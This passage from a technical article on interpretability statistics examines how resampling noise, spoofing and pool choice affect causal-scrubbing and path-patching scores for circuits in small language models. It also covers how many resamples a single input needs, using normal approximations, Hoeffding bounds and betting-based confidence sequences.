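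The median share depended on the size of the parts. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, it was 88.6% with one ranking method and 78.4% with another. When they were individual neurons inside the MLP layers, it was 3.9% and 4.5%. Even for heads and layers, parts that appeared in every prompt's circuit made up only 38.5% of a circuit on average with the first method.

Despite these high figures, the model may not solve all the prompts in the same way. With the first method, circuits for two different tasks also had an average overlap of 0.56, on a scale from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). When the researchers set the activations in a task's circuit to zero, accuracy on that task fell only 0.7 percentage points more than when they did the same to another task's circuit. Many of the recurring parts were MLP layers that the model seems to need for almost anything. A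 hypothesis stated in terms of heads and layers may therefore score well on an input even if the model handles that input by a different mechanism inside the same layers.

The low figures for neurons are also hard to interpret, because some of the difference between two prompts' circuits may come from errors in the ranking. Even on the same prompt, the two ranking methods agreed only weakly on the importance of heads and layers, with a rank correlation of 0.36. None of these percentages is a faithfulness score for a single input, since the researchers measured the effects of removing parts as accuracy over 200 test prompts.

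### How many source inputs stand behind each score

To separate real differences between prompts from chance differences between their source inputs, a tester has to score each prompt with many source inputs and average the results. None of the four studies reports doing this.

| Study | Prompts | Replacement activations | Could a new draw change one prompt's score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, IOI | Not stated | Average over a set of other prompts | Only by changing the set |
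| Wu and colleagues | 1,000 per task | One partner prompt | Yes for IOI, no for agreement |
| Rai and colleagues | 200 test prompts per variant | One partner prompt | Yes |
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | 1,000 to find circuits, 200 to test them | One partner prompt to rank parts, zeros to remove them | No score for single prompts |

Miller and colleagues come closest because they average activations over source inputs before running the altered model. Once the set of other prompts is fixed, each score is fixed too, so the spread they found reflects differences between prompts under that test. But a network's response to an average activation can differ from its average response to the individual activations, so this spread may not match the one that resampling would give. The scores also depend on the set of other prompts, and they rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over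 more of them.

For agreement, Wu and colleagues create the partner by switching a noun or verb between singular and plural. There is nothing to redraw, so the variation between these prompts contains no resampling noise. It does depend on the choice of partner, and a different kind of partner could give different scores. For IOI, the partner contains an arbitrary third name, and another name could change the result. (Wu and colleagues use "resampling variance" for something else, namely how much the discovered circuit changes when the search uses a new batch of prompts.)

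In the experiments by Rai and colleagues, each prompt's partner contains a random name or box label, or is an unrelated sum. Each prompt keeps the same partner throughout. The researchers estimate the noise floor by redrawing prompts and their partners together, so it includes variation from both but doesn't show how much each contributes.

The floor does allow a rough estimate of the two combined. If the scores of random samples are approximately normally distributed, 95% of the differences between two of them are smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}$ standard errors. For the median floor and 200 prompts, the standard deviation for a single prompt is then about

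$$\frac{5.6}{1.96\sqrt{2}} \times \sqrt{200} \approx 29 \text{ percentage points}$$

The score is a ratio of means, so these points are percentages of the model's average effect over the dataset, not of its effect on each prompt. This keeps prompts where the model's effect is small from dominating the estimate. The same calculation gives about 7 points for the lowest floor and 112 for the highest. For a typical variant, the circuit's error on a single prompt varies by more than a quarter of the model's average effect. The data don't show how much smaller this variation would be if each prompt had many partners instead of one.

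## How much random resampling moves one input's score

When a tester makes one scrubbed run on each of many inputs, the losses vary for two reasons. The hypothesis handles some inputs better than others, and each run uses different source inputs. A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, separates the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,s}[L(x,s)] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_s[L(x,s)]\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x[\mu(x)]$$

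The left side is the variance of single-run losses over the dataset, and it is the sum of two terms. The first is the resampling variance, averaged over inputs, where resampling variance is how much the loss on one input varies when only the source inputs change. The second is the between-input variance, which is how much the mean scrubbed loss $\mu(x)$ varies from input to input.

Evaluations of language models have the same structure, because a model that samples its answers can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of evaluation scores into data variance (between questions) and prediction variance (between answers to the same question). In a scrubbing test, the reference inputs correspond to the questions, and the draws of source inputs correspond to the sampled answers.

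### Why one run per input cannot separate the two

The standard algorithm makes a single run on each reference input. This is enough for a dataset average, because its standard error depends only on the total variance and the number of runs. But with only one loss per input, we can estimate the total variance without being able to tell how much of it comes from random resampling and how much from differences between inputs.

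In the XOR example, the model returns the first of two bits, and the label is 1 when exactly one bit is 1. Under the true hypothesis that the model returns the first bit, every source input shares that bit with the reference input, so the loss is always 0 on 00 and 10 and always 1 on 01 and 11. Under the false hypothesis that the model returns the second bit, the loss on every input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In both cases, about half the losses in a long list of single runs are 0 and half are 1, with a variance of 0.25. This variance is entirely between inputs under the true hypothesis and entirely due to resampling under the false one.

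Running each input twice distinguishes the two cases. Two runs on the same input always agree if the hypothesis is true and disagree half the time if it is false.

More generally, suppose a tester makes $K$ runs on each of $N$ inputs. Let $\bar{L}_i$ be the mean loss on input $i$ and $v_i$ the sample variance of its $K$ losses. The average of the $v_i$, written $\bar{v}$, estimates the average resampling variance. The variance of the means overestimates the between-input variance, because each mean still contains some noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the size of this noise for questions that a model answers $K$ times: it is the variance of one answer's score divided by $K$. Subtracting it gives

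$$\text{between-input variance} \approx \mathrm{Var}_i(\bar{L}_i) - \frac{\bar{v}}{K}$$

Two runs per input are enough to calculate this, although the estimate can come out negative by chance if the inputs hardly differ.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* also warns against calculating a standard error as if all $NK$ answers were independent. Suppose a tester in the XOR example, under the true hypothesis, makes 100 runs on each of 100 random inputs. Treating the 10,000 losses as independent gives a standard error of 0.005, but the correct figure is 0.05 because every run on the same input gives the same loss.

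### An estimate for the parenthesis checker

The published results for the parenthesis checker do not include repeated runs on the same string, but they allow a rough estimate. Experiment 1a, which treats only three heads as important, gave a mean loss of 0.52 with a standard error of 0.04 over 2,000 runs. A standard error is the standard deviation of one run divided by the square root of the number of runs, so

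$$\text{standard deviation of one run} \approx 0.04 \times \sqrt{2000} \approx 1.8$$

The variance of one run is therefore about 3.2. The mean loss was 1.31 on balanced strings, which make up 26% of the data, and 0.25 on unbalanced ones. The gap between these two means contributes

$$0.26 \times 0.74 \times (1.31 - 0.25)^2 \approx 0.22$$

This is only about 7% of the total. The same calculation can be done for experiments 1b and 3a. Experiment 1b adds a check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Experiment 3a keeps this check and makes the claim about head 2.1 more specific by giving the head a separately drawn string for each position in its input. The published results don't include 3a's mean loss on unbalanced strings, but the overall mean of 0.97 and the balanced mean of 3.61 imply that it was about 0.04.

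| Experiment | Mean loss | Variance of one run | Part due to the gap between balanced and unbalanced strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.52 | 3.2 | 0.22 (7%) |
| 1b | 0.30 | 1.8 | 0.04 (2%) |
| 3a | 0.97 | 7.2 | 2.4 (34%) |

These figures are imprecise because the standard errors have only one significant digit. A true value between 0.035 and 0.045 would round to 0.04, so the total variance in experiment 1a could be from about 2.5 to 4.1, and the share due to the gap could be from 5% to 9%. In experiment 3a, that share could be from 29% to 40%.

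The rest of the variance may include differences between unbalanced strings as well as resampling noise. In experiment 1a, every balanced string has the same expected loss, so runs on balanced strings differ only because of the random draws. But the unbalanced strings fall into three classes, depending on which checks they fail, and the classes may have different expected losses. Suppose one class makes up a tenth of the unbalanced strings and accounts for all of their loss. Its mean loss would be 2.5, and the between-input variance would rise by 0.42 to about 0.64, or 20% of the total. A smaller class with a higher loss could add more. Repeated runs on a few strings from each class would show how much their expected losses differ.

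If the three classes have similar means, a single run in experiment 1a has a standard deviation of about 1.7 around its input's mean. That exceeds the 1.06 difference between balanced and unbalanced strings. The standard deviation is about 40 percentage points on the dataset's scale of loss recovered, where 100 points correspond to a loss of about 4.3. One run on one string therefore gives a very imprecise estimate of that string's score.

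This is an average over strings, and the resampling variance may differ between inputs. Someone testing a particular $x$ should estimate the variance from repeated runs on $x$ rather than use the dataset average.

### Rare swaps with very large losses

The spread is so wide partly because the network is very confident even when a swap makes its answer wrong. With shuffled outputs, the parenthesis checker was wrong in 39% of runs and had a mean loss of 4.30. Its correct answers had almost no loss, so its wrong answers had an average loss of about 11, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 1 in 60,000.

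Suppose one swap in 100 produces a loss of about 11 on a certain input, and the others leave the loss near zero. The mean scrubbed loss is then 0.11, but the standard deviation across runs is 1.1. A tester who makes 20 runs has an 82% chance of missing the harmful swap and reporting a loss near zero. If the swap occurs once in those 20 runs, the tester reports a mean loss of 0.55, five times the true mean.

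Experiment 1a shows a milder form of this pattern. The scrubbed network was wrong in only 12% of runs. If its loss was again low when it answered correctly, the wrong runs account for nearly all of the mean loss of 0.52, averaging about 4.3 each. Few runs would then have a loss close to the mean.

### The number of source inputs

Testing the most detailed hypothesis about the parenthesis checker uses many more source inputs than experiment 1a. Redwood Research counts up to 51 in each run: four for head 1.0, four for head 2.0, 42 for head 2.1 and one for everything else. More source inputs can make the result more or less variable, depending on how the network uses them.

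If a later part of the network adds up many small contributions, errors from independent draws tend to average out. But head 2.1 responds strongly to a failure at any single position, so one bad draw can be enough to change the answer. Suppose that each draw has a 5% chance of carrying a misleading signal. With one draw, 5% of runs fail. With 40 draws, the proportion is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%$$

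Loss on balanced strings was high in experiment 3a because some of the resampled source strings carried a signal of imbalance. Each source string had to pass the horizon check at the position where it was used, but that check does not exactly match what the network computes. With up to 40 separate draws, most runs probably included at least one string with this signal, and head 2.1's output indicated "unbalanced" most of the time.

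More draws per run can turn an occasional failure into one that happens in almost every run. The resampling variance may then be small, so a small variance alone does not support the hypothesis.

To find out which draws raise the loss, a tester can replace one part at a time and look at the source inputs behind the highest losses. The researchers did this for single positions in the input to head 2.1 and found that the end-of-string marker carries information about the last parenthesis. Adding this to the hypothesis reduced the loss by about two standard errors. The method suits a single input because the tester can keep $x$ and all the other source inputs fixed while redrawing one.

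### Why noise raises the mean loss

Resampling noise makes the mean loss less certain, but it also makes it higher. This is because the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, is convex: its graph curves upwards, so the average loss at several probabilities is at least as high as the loss at their average. If $p_s$ is the probability that the altered network gives the correct answer in one run, then

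$$\mathbb{E}_s[-\log p_s] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}_s[p_s]$$

Suppose $p_s$ is 0.99 in half the runs and 0.01 in the other half. The mean loss is 2.31. If the tester averages the outputs first, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. More runs do not close this gap, because the gap is a difference between two expected values and not a sampling error.

For squared error, averaging the outputs over the runs before scoring gives a lower score than averaging the scores of the individual runs, and the difference equals the variance of the output over the runs. Averaging the outputs first would also lower the KL divergence from the intact model's output, because that divergence is convex in the altered output.

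The mean loss better matches a claim that each permitted swap is harmless, because the loss of the averaged output can be fairly low even when many individual runs are badly wrong. If both losses are high, the altered network tends towards the wrong answer overall. If the mean loss is much higher than the loss of the averaged output, the network is probably confident in each run but gives different answers depending on the draw.

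Overconfidence may also explain why the most detailed hypothesis about the parenthesis checker had a higher loss than a constant guess. One researcher expected that rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs to suitable levels of confidence would make it do much better than the constant guess, but did not report testing this.

### Drawing source inputs together or separately

When several parts of the network need replacement activations, the tester can take them all from one source input or draw a separate one for each. This choice affects the spread because the errors from different parts may be correlated. If $e_1, \dots, e_m$ are errors that a later part of the network adds up, then

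$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_j e_j\Big) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(e_j) + 2\sum_{j<k} \mathrm{Cov}(e_j, e_k)$$

Separate draws remove the covariances between errors. Suppose four errors each have variance $v$ and are identical when they come from the same source input. Their sum has variance $16v$ with a shared source input and $4v$ with separate draws, so separate draws halve the standard deviation. Since the loss is convex, the smaller spread can also lower the mean loss, which makes the hypothesis look better without any new evidence about the network.

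This happened with head 2.1. In experiment 3a, its whole input at each position came from one string, and the hypothesis recovered 77% of the loss. The researchers then made the hypothesis more specific by splitting this input into parts:

| How each position's input is drawn | Mean loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All parts from one string (3a) | 0.97 | 77% |
| Three important parts from one string, the rest from another (3d) | 0.81 | 81% |
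| Each of the three important parts from its own string, the rest from a fourth (3c) | 0.69 | 84% |

The more specific hypotheses scored higher, even though they permit more swaps and so should be harder to satisfy. The researchers explain that a string's misleading signal of imbalance is spread over several parts of the input, and mixing parts from different strings sometimes cancels it. They concluded that the improvement was not legitimate, because the more specific hypotheses also permit the tester to draw all the parts from the same string. An adversary could insist on this, which would reproduce the result of 3a.

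Separate draws can also have the opposite effect when one component compensates for another. If their errors on the same source input are $e$ and $-e$, the errors cancel when drawn together, but their sum has a variance of $2v$ when they are drawn separately. Separate draws may then make a reasonable hypothesis look worse, because they break a correlation that the network relies on.

On a single input, separate draws can both improve the score and make it look more precise. A reasonable safeguard is to test $x$ with separate draws and with a shared draw, where the hypothesis allows, and report both results. Path patching avoids part of this problem because all unimportant paths share one source input by default.

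### Replacements that carry misleading information

Testers usually replace an activation to see what happens when the network loses the information it carried, but the replacement also adds information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about $x$ that the network needs. Spoofing inserts information that makes the network treat $x$ as a different input, or that conflicts with the other activations and produces a combination that did not occur in training.

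An appendix to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* illustrates the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, each with its own label. The classifier relies entirely on one component to distinguish them, and it always gives the correct label a probability of 1. Without that component's information, a sensible output would give each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from the original output would be $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. But if the tester inserts the component's activation on the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite.

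In this example, spoofing also adds to resampling variance. If the pool contains both inputs, half the draws don't increase the loss and the other half make it infinite, so no number of runs would give a stable mean. Deletion alone would give a loss of 0.69 every time.

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's activation with the same constant on every input. The constant is chosen to keep the altered outputs as close as possible to the model's own on average. Optimal ablation's average loss over the dataset is never higher than resample ablation's. If the replacement is drawn independently of $x$, its expected loss is an average of the losses from fixed replacements, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. Both methods remove all of the component's information about $x$, so Li and Janson attribute the whole difference in loss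 to spoofing.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* compares optimal ablation with resample ablation on the IOI task, replacing one attention head or MLP layer of GPT-2 small at a time. The average loss, measured as KL divergence, was 0.0035 with optimal ablation and 0.0559 with resample ablation. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was only 17.7% of the loss from resample ablation, so spoofing accounted for more than four fifths of the resampling loss. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, the best one found with optimal ablation had an 88% lower loss than the best one found with resample ablation.

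Spoofing also depends on the pool. The IOI prompts use several sentence templates, so a source prompt may differ from the reference prompt at nearly every position. The prompts in a year-completion task all share one template and differ only in the topic and the years. Resample ablation gave a relatively high loss on IOI and a relatively low loss on the year task, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* attributes the gap to this difference in templates. Limiting the pool to prompts with the same template as $x$ should therefore reduce the noise, but the test then misses any part of the network that responds to the template.

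Despite these results, a large loss under resample ablation is still evidence against the claim that a component is unimportant. Redwood Research calls a component unimportant if it carries nothing relevant to the task, in which case replacing its activation with one from another input should not hurt the network's performance. But a large loss may greatly exaggerate how much the network depends on the component's information.

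*Optimal ablation for interpretability* acknowledges that optimal ablation does not remove spoofing entirely and may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. The method's advantage over resampling holds only on average, so on a particular $x$ the constant may do worse than a random source input. Optimal ablation can still serve as a second test, with the constants chosen on the original dataset and not on $x$. A fixed constant adds no resampling variance, so one run is enough. If the constants leave the output on $x$ almost unchanged while random source inputs cause large and variable losses, those losses are more likely due to spoofing than to missing information.

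## How many resamples one input needs

The number of resamples one input needs depends on the decision the score has to support. Five may be enough to tell whether the model keeps its answer in most resamples, but estimating the mean scrubbed loss to within 0.1 may take more than a thousand. The tester should therefore first determine which quantity matters and how large an error would change the decision. The figures in this section are for 95% confidence and count runs on one input $x$, each with a fresh, independent draw of source inputs.

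### Mean loss

If the loss on $x$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across resamples, a 95% interval for the mean of $K$ runs extends about $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{K}$ on each side. For an interval with half-width $h$, the tester therefore needs

$$K = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{h}\right)^2$$

If the standard deviation is 1.8, the rough figure for a single run on the parenthesis checker, it takes about 50 resamples to estimate the mean loss to within 0.5 and about 1,245 to estimate it to within 0.1. These margins are about 12 and 2 percentage points on that network's scale of loss recovered.

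Often the tester only needs to know whether the mean loss is above or below a limit. If the true mean is 0.5 below the limit, 50 runs are too few, because the top of the interval will fall below the limit only about half the time. For an 80% chance of a clear result, the tester should replace 1.96 in the formula with 2.8 and $h$ with the distance from the true mean to the limit. This gives about 100 runs for a distance of 0.5 and about 2,500 for a distance of 0.1.

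The formula relies on the mean of the runs being roughly normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when $K$ is small and a few runs have very high losses. In the earlier example, where one swap in 100 produces a loss of about 11, there is a 61% chance that the harmful swap never occurs in 50 runs. The estimated standard deviation is then close to zero, and the tester reports a very narrow interval around zero. The 95% interval therefore misses the true mean most of the time. As a reasonable check, the tester can remove the run with the highest loss and recalculate the mean. If the mean moves by more than the half-width, the tester needs more runs. But this check can't detect a harmful swap that has not yet occurred.

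### Scores between 0 and 1

Some scores cannot fall outside a known range, such as the probability that the altered network gives to the model's original answer. Hoeffding's inequality then provides an interval that holds at any sample size and for any distribution within the range. For a score between 0 and 1 and an error probability of $\alpha$, the required number is

$$K \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2h^2}$$

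With $\alpha = 0.05$, a half-width of 0.1 takes 185 resamples and a half-width of 0.05 takes 738. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies this bound to circuit evaluations that average over inputs and interventions together. The bound also works for a single input, because it requires only independent runs and a bounded score.

The bound is conservative because it allows for the largest variance possible within the range. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) note in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that Hoeffding's interval does not become narrower when the data vary less. Even if the score is always between 0.90 and 0.95, the formula requires 185 runs for a half-width of 0.1.

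Loss has no upper limit, so the tester would have to cap it before using the bound. With a cap of 12, estimating the mean to within 0.5 takes 1,063 runs, compared with about 50 under the normal approximation. The result also estimates the mean of the capped loss, which may be lower than the mean of the uncapped loss.

Asiaee's measure of recovery is similarly capped. It is the share of the model's behaviour that returns when the tester restores a circuit's activations, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. Asiaee considers capping often acceptable because extreme values may come from activations unlike those the network normally produces. But on a single input, the cap can hide a serious mismatch. A circuit that produces three times the model's effect in every run would get a perfect score of 1.

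### Whether the answer flips

The simplest score is whether the altered network's top answer differs from the intact model's answer on $x$. If the answer flips in a proportion $p$ of all possible resamples, the chance of seeing no flips in $K$ runs is $(1-p)^K$. To rule out a flip rate of $p$ or more, the tester needs enough flip-free runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$K \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

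Five resamples without a flip are enough to rule out a flip rate above 50%. Fifty-nine rule out a rate above 5%, and 299 rule out a rate above 1%.

A plan that allows one flip needs 93 runs for the 5% limit and 473 for the 1% limit. The tester has to choose this plan before starting. Suppose the true flip rate is exactly 5%, and the tester plans 59 runs but extends the test to 93 if exactly one flip occurs. The chance of no flips in the first 59 runs is 4.85%, and the chance of one flip in those runs and none in the next 34 is 2.63%. The tester then has about a 7.5% chance of wrongly reporting a rate below 5%, and further extensions would raise that chance.

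Flip counts work better than the mean loss when failures are rare. In the example where one swap in 100 is harmful, 50 runs without a flip rule out only flip rates above about 6%, so a tester who reports this limit hasn't wrongly ruled out the harmful swap. But flip counts don't measure drops in confidence that leave the top answer unchanged.

### A pilot run

The formula for the mean loss requires an estimate of $\sigma$, which the tester can get from pilot runs. With 30 pilot runs and roughly normal losses, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 13%. Since $K$ depends on its square, the planned number of runs is off by about 26%. This is accurate enough for planning, but skewed losses make the error larger. In the example with the harmful swap, 30 pilot runs have a 74% chance of missing the swap, and the tester would then plan almost no further runs.

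Using at least 59 pilot runs is a reasonable precaution, because it gives a 95% chance of seeing any given kind of failure that occurs in at least one run in 20. The tester should also leave the pilot out of the final mean. A pilot that happens to contain few high losses lowers both the mean and the planned number of runs, so including it would bias the final mean downward.

The estimate may not hold for another input or hypothesis. Rai and colleagues estimated the noise in their circuit scores separately for each task variant and circuit size. A tester with several inputs should similarly run a pilot on each one.

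### Stopping early

Many testers will want to check the results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that an analyst cannot keep recalculating an ordinary confidence interval, choose when to stop based on the data, and then draw conclusions from the interval. Each look is another chance to stop on an unlucky result, as in the test that grew from 59 runs to 93.

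A confidence sequence solves this problem by giving an interval at every sample size, with a 95% probability that all of the intervals contain the true mean. The tester can then stop at any time or add more runs. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) points out that these intervals have to be wider than ordinary confidence intervals.

The simplest version applies Hoeffding's inequality at every sample size and divides the total error probability $\alpha$ among them. Asiaee allots $6\alpha/(\pi^2K^2)$ to sample size $K$, and these shares add up to $\alpha$. This rule allows stopping early, but reaching a half-width of 0.1 takes 889 runs instead of 185.

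Tests based on betting usually need far fewer resamples. To test whether the flip rate on $x$ is below 5%, the tester starts with one imaginary dollar and bets before each resample that the answer will not flip. The payoffs make the bet fair if the flip rate is exactly 5% and unfavourable if it is higher. If the true rate is 5% or more, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is therefore at most 1 in 20. The tester can stop once it reaches 20 dollars and conclude that the rate is below 5%.

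Suppose the tester expects a flip rate of about 1%. A suitable bet multiplies the money by the ratio of the two probabilities of what happened:

$$\text{no flip: } \frac{0.99}{0.95} \approx 1.042, \qquad \text{flip: } \frac{0.01}{0.05} = 0.2$$

At a flip rate of 5%, the average factor is $0.95 \times 1.042 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 1$, so the bet is fair. If the first 39 runs have no flips, the money grows to 5.0 dollars. A flip on run 40 reduces it to 1.0, about where it started. If there are no more flips, the money passes 20 dollars on run 113, and the tester can stop.

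The table compares this test with plans that fix both the number of runs and the permitted number of flips in advance:

| Flips | Runs needed with a fixed plan | Runs needed with the betting test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

The betting test takes about a quarter more runs in each row, but the tester doesn't have to choose a row beforehand. Each flip adds 40 runs.

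The tester can use a second bet to detect a high flip rate early. If the tester expects a high rate to be about 20%, a flip multiplies the money by $0.20/0.05 = 4$ and any other run multiplies it by $0.80/0.95 \approx 0.84$. Three flips in the first nine runs bring the money to 22.8 dollars, which is enough to conclude that the rate is above 5%. The tester can make both bets on the same runs with separate money. Unless the rate is exactly 5%, only one of the two conclusions can be wrong, so the chance of a wrong conclusion remains at most 5%.

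The same idea works for any score between 0 and 1. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas bet separately against each possible value of the mean and exclude a value once the bets against it have multiplied the starting money by 20. The remaining values form the interval, which is narrower when the scores vary little.

Asiaee compared the two kinds of confidence sequence on circuits for the IOI task. The betting version needed 102 runs to show that a circuit of 13 heads in GPT-2 small recovered at least 90% of the behaviour on average, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,875. Another experiment compared a small image classifier with an unpruned copy of itself, so the two could never disagree. Showing at least 90% agreement still took 889 runs with the Hoeffding version and 64 with the betting version. A tester who had fixed the number of runs in advance would have needed only 29. These experiments drew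 new inputs in each run, so the savings on a single input may differ.

Plain random sampling is a sensible default, because it took fewer runs than sampling suspicious cases more often in two of Asiaee's comparisons on the image classifier. The alternatives were a fixed preference for influential neurons and a preference that adapted to earlier failures, both with weights to correct for the uneven sampling. When the task was to show that agreement was at least 90% and its true value was about 92%, the median number of runs was 1,217 with plain random sampling, 1,708 with the fixed preference and 3,800 with the adaptive one. When the task was to show that a poor approximation agreed less than 70% of the time, the medians were 88 with plain random sampling, 201 with the fixed preference and 118 with the adaptive one.

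Early stopping can also help when the tester compares a circuit with random circuits of the same size on $x$. Each draw is a new circuit, while the source inputs stay the same. If $b$ of $T$ random circuits score at least as well as the proposed one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(T+1)$, so it cannot reach 0.05 with fewer than 19 random circuits. Besag and Clifford's rule stops the test once a set number of random circuits have scored at least as well as the proposed one. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) describes a version that can also stop early with a positive result. If the set number is 10, a positive result at the 5% level takes 190 draws plus one for each random circuit that did at least as well. An ordinary test planned with 999 draws would take at least 950. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) extends the approach to tests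 that the tester can stop at any time and resume later.

### The same source inputs for two hypotheses

When a tester compares two hypotheses on $x$, the quantity of interest is the difference between their losses. If both losses have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the difference has a variance of

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

With separate draws for each hypothesis, the correlation $\rho$ is zero. If $\sigma$ is 1.8, the tester then needs 623 runs per hypothesis to estimate the difference to within 0.2. With the same source inputs for both, a draw that produces a high loss under one hypothesis often does so under the other. If $\rho$ is 0.9, 63 runs per hypothesis are enough.

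Asiaee recommends this design for comparing circuits and used it to compare two ways of simplifying the image classifier. The estimated difference was 0.033. The Hoeffding interval extended 0.067 in each direction and included zero. On the same data, the betting interval extended only 0.016 in each direction, so it excluded zero and supported a difference.

Sharing source inputs is easy in path patching, because any source input is allowed under any hypothesis. In causal scrubbing, two hypotheses may require different matches. For example, when $x$ is a balanced string, experiments 1a and 1b on the parenthesis checker both require the source strings for heads 1.0 and 2.0 to have equal counts of opening and closing parentheses, but 1b also requires them to start with an opening parenthesis. The tester can draw a string for 1a and reuse it in 1b if it meets the extra condition, drawing a new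 one for 1b only if it doesn't. All the other source inputs can be the same. Each experiment still draws from the correct set of strings with the correct probabilities.

### Listing every permitted swap

If the pool is small, the tester may be able to make every permitted swap once, which gives the exact mean over the pool with no resampling noise. In path patching with a pool of 80 source inputs, this takes 80 runs.

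In the XOR example, the false hypothesis allows only two source inputs for each of the four inputs, so eight runs give the exact mean of 0.5, which 10,000 resamples only approximated.

In causal scrubbing, the number of possible runs is the product of the candidate counts for the separate draws. Three draws with 5, 8 and 10 candidates allow 400 runs, which is manageable. For a balanced string in experiment 1a, each of the three matched draws has at least 26,000 candidates and the unrestricted draw has 100,000, which allows more than $10^{18}$ runs.

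Between these extremes, the tester can draw without replacement, so that no run occurs twice. If there are $M$ equally likely runs and sampling with replacement would take $K_0$, the tester needs only

$$K = \frac{K_0\,M}{K_0 + M - 1}$$

For example, if $K_0$ is 1,245 and only 500 runs are possible, 357 of them are enough. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also provide betting intervals for this kind of sampling.

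### What more resamples cannot fix

Even an exact mean over a pool of source inputs is only an estimate of the mean over the population the pool came from. Suppose a tester draws 20 source inputs at random from a large population in which the losses have a standard deviation of 1.8. With 10,000 path patching runs, the tester can find the mean over those 20 to within about 0.04. But the population mean could easily differ from the pool mean by 0.8, because the tester has sampled only 20 inputs.

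The same limit applies to flips. If none of the 20 source inputs flips the answer, the tester can rule out only flip rates above 14% in the population, however often the runs are repeated. To rule out rates above 5%, the tester needs 59 independently drawn source inputs. In causal scrubbing, a few source inputs can produce many different combinations, but the runs reuse the same activations, so they are not independent evidence about the population. A tester should therefore report the number of distinct source inputs for each draw as well as the number of runs.

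A larger pool doesn't help if every source input shares a property with $x$, because more runs then only make a biased estimate more precise. The score also depends on which swaps the tester makes. One simplified version of Asiaee's image classifier agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each retained neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Sampling error is small compared with this difference, so a precise score is of little use unless the tester also states which swaps it covers.

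More runs can't correct an unsuitable measure either. Wu and colleagues found an unfaithfulness of about 80 for the agreement prompt, but its partner is fixed, so repeating the test would give the same value every time. In Asiaee's experiments with a 50% chance of swapping, one simplified network scored 0.674 when measured by agreement on the top answer and 0.578 when measured by a capped KL divergence. The confidence intervals did not overlap, so the gap came from the choice of measure rather than from too few runs.

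A precise score can also favour the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compared circuits whose mechanism was already known with altered versions of the same size. Some altered versions got a higher faithfulness score than the original, although they reproduced much less of the model's behaviour on new data. This happened even when the score and the check on new data used the same kind of activation swap.

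Finally, a false account of the mechanism can pass on every input and in every resample. If the hypothesis is only that some part of a network sorts a list, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish quicksort from mergesort, because both produce the same sorted list. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* demonstrates this with a small program that takes two digits. The hypothesis described a different calculation from the one the program used, but the two always gave the same answer. After 10,000 resamples, the scrubbed loss was 0, compared with 0.49 for random labels. To tell the two calculations apart, the tester would need a more detailed hypothesis about the intermediate steps.

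## When a verdict on one input can be trusted

Suppose a team trusts its hypothesis about how a model picks the right name in a sentence. On a new sentence $x$, the circuit's output is far from the model's, and the team concludes that the model found the name in some other way. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The hypothesis scores well on ordinary inputs of the same kind as $x$.
2. The resampling pool suits $x$.
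3. The swaps do not disrupt the model by themselves, whatever mechanism it uses.
4. A different mechanism would have made the score worse.

A bad score is evidence for another mechanism only if bad scores are more common under another mechanism than under the usual one. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{other} \mid \text{bad score})}{P(\text{usual} \mid \text{bad score})} = \frac{P(\text{bad score} \mid \text{other})}{P(\text{bad score} \mid \text{usual})} \times \frac{P(\text{other})}{P(\text{usual})}$$

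The first three premises imply that $P(\text{bad score} \mid \text{usual})$ is small, and the fourth implies that $P(\text{bad score} \mid \text{other})$ is large. The last fraction depends on how often other mechanisms occur.

### Checking the premises

Published circuits often do not satisfy the first premise. Scores for the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small vary so much between prompts that 60% on a new sentence would not be unusual. Inputs "of the same kind" may also be a narrower group than the inputs of one task, since some circuits do badly on variants of their own task.

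The pool may be empty or too narrow for $x$, or its inputs may differ from $x$ in format. A simple check is to use the same pool to score a few ordinary inputs with the same length and format as $x$. If they also score badly, the pool or the format is probably the cause of the bad score on $x$.

For the third premise, the tester needs to know how much damage any disturbance of the same size would do. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured this in image classifiers. They replaced the output of one block of the network at a time with its average. In a control run, they shuffled the resulting change across the block's output channels before adding it. The shuffled change had the same size and entered at the same place, but was no longer related to what the block had computed.

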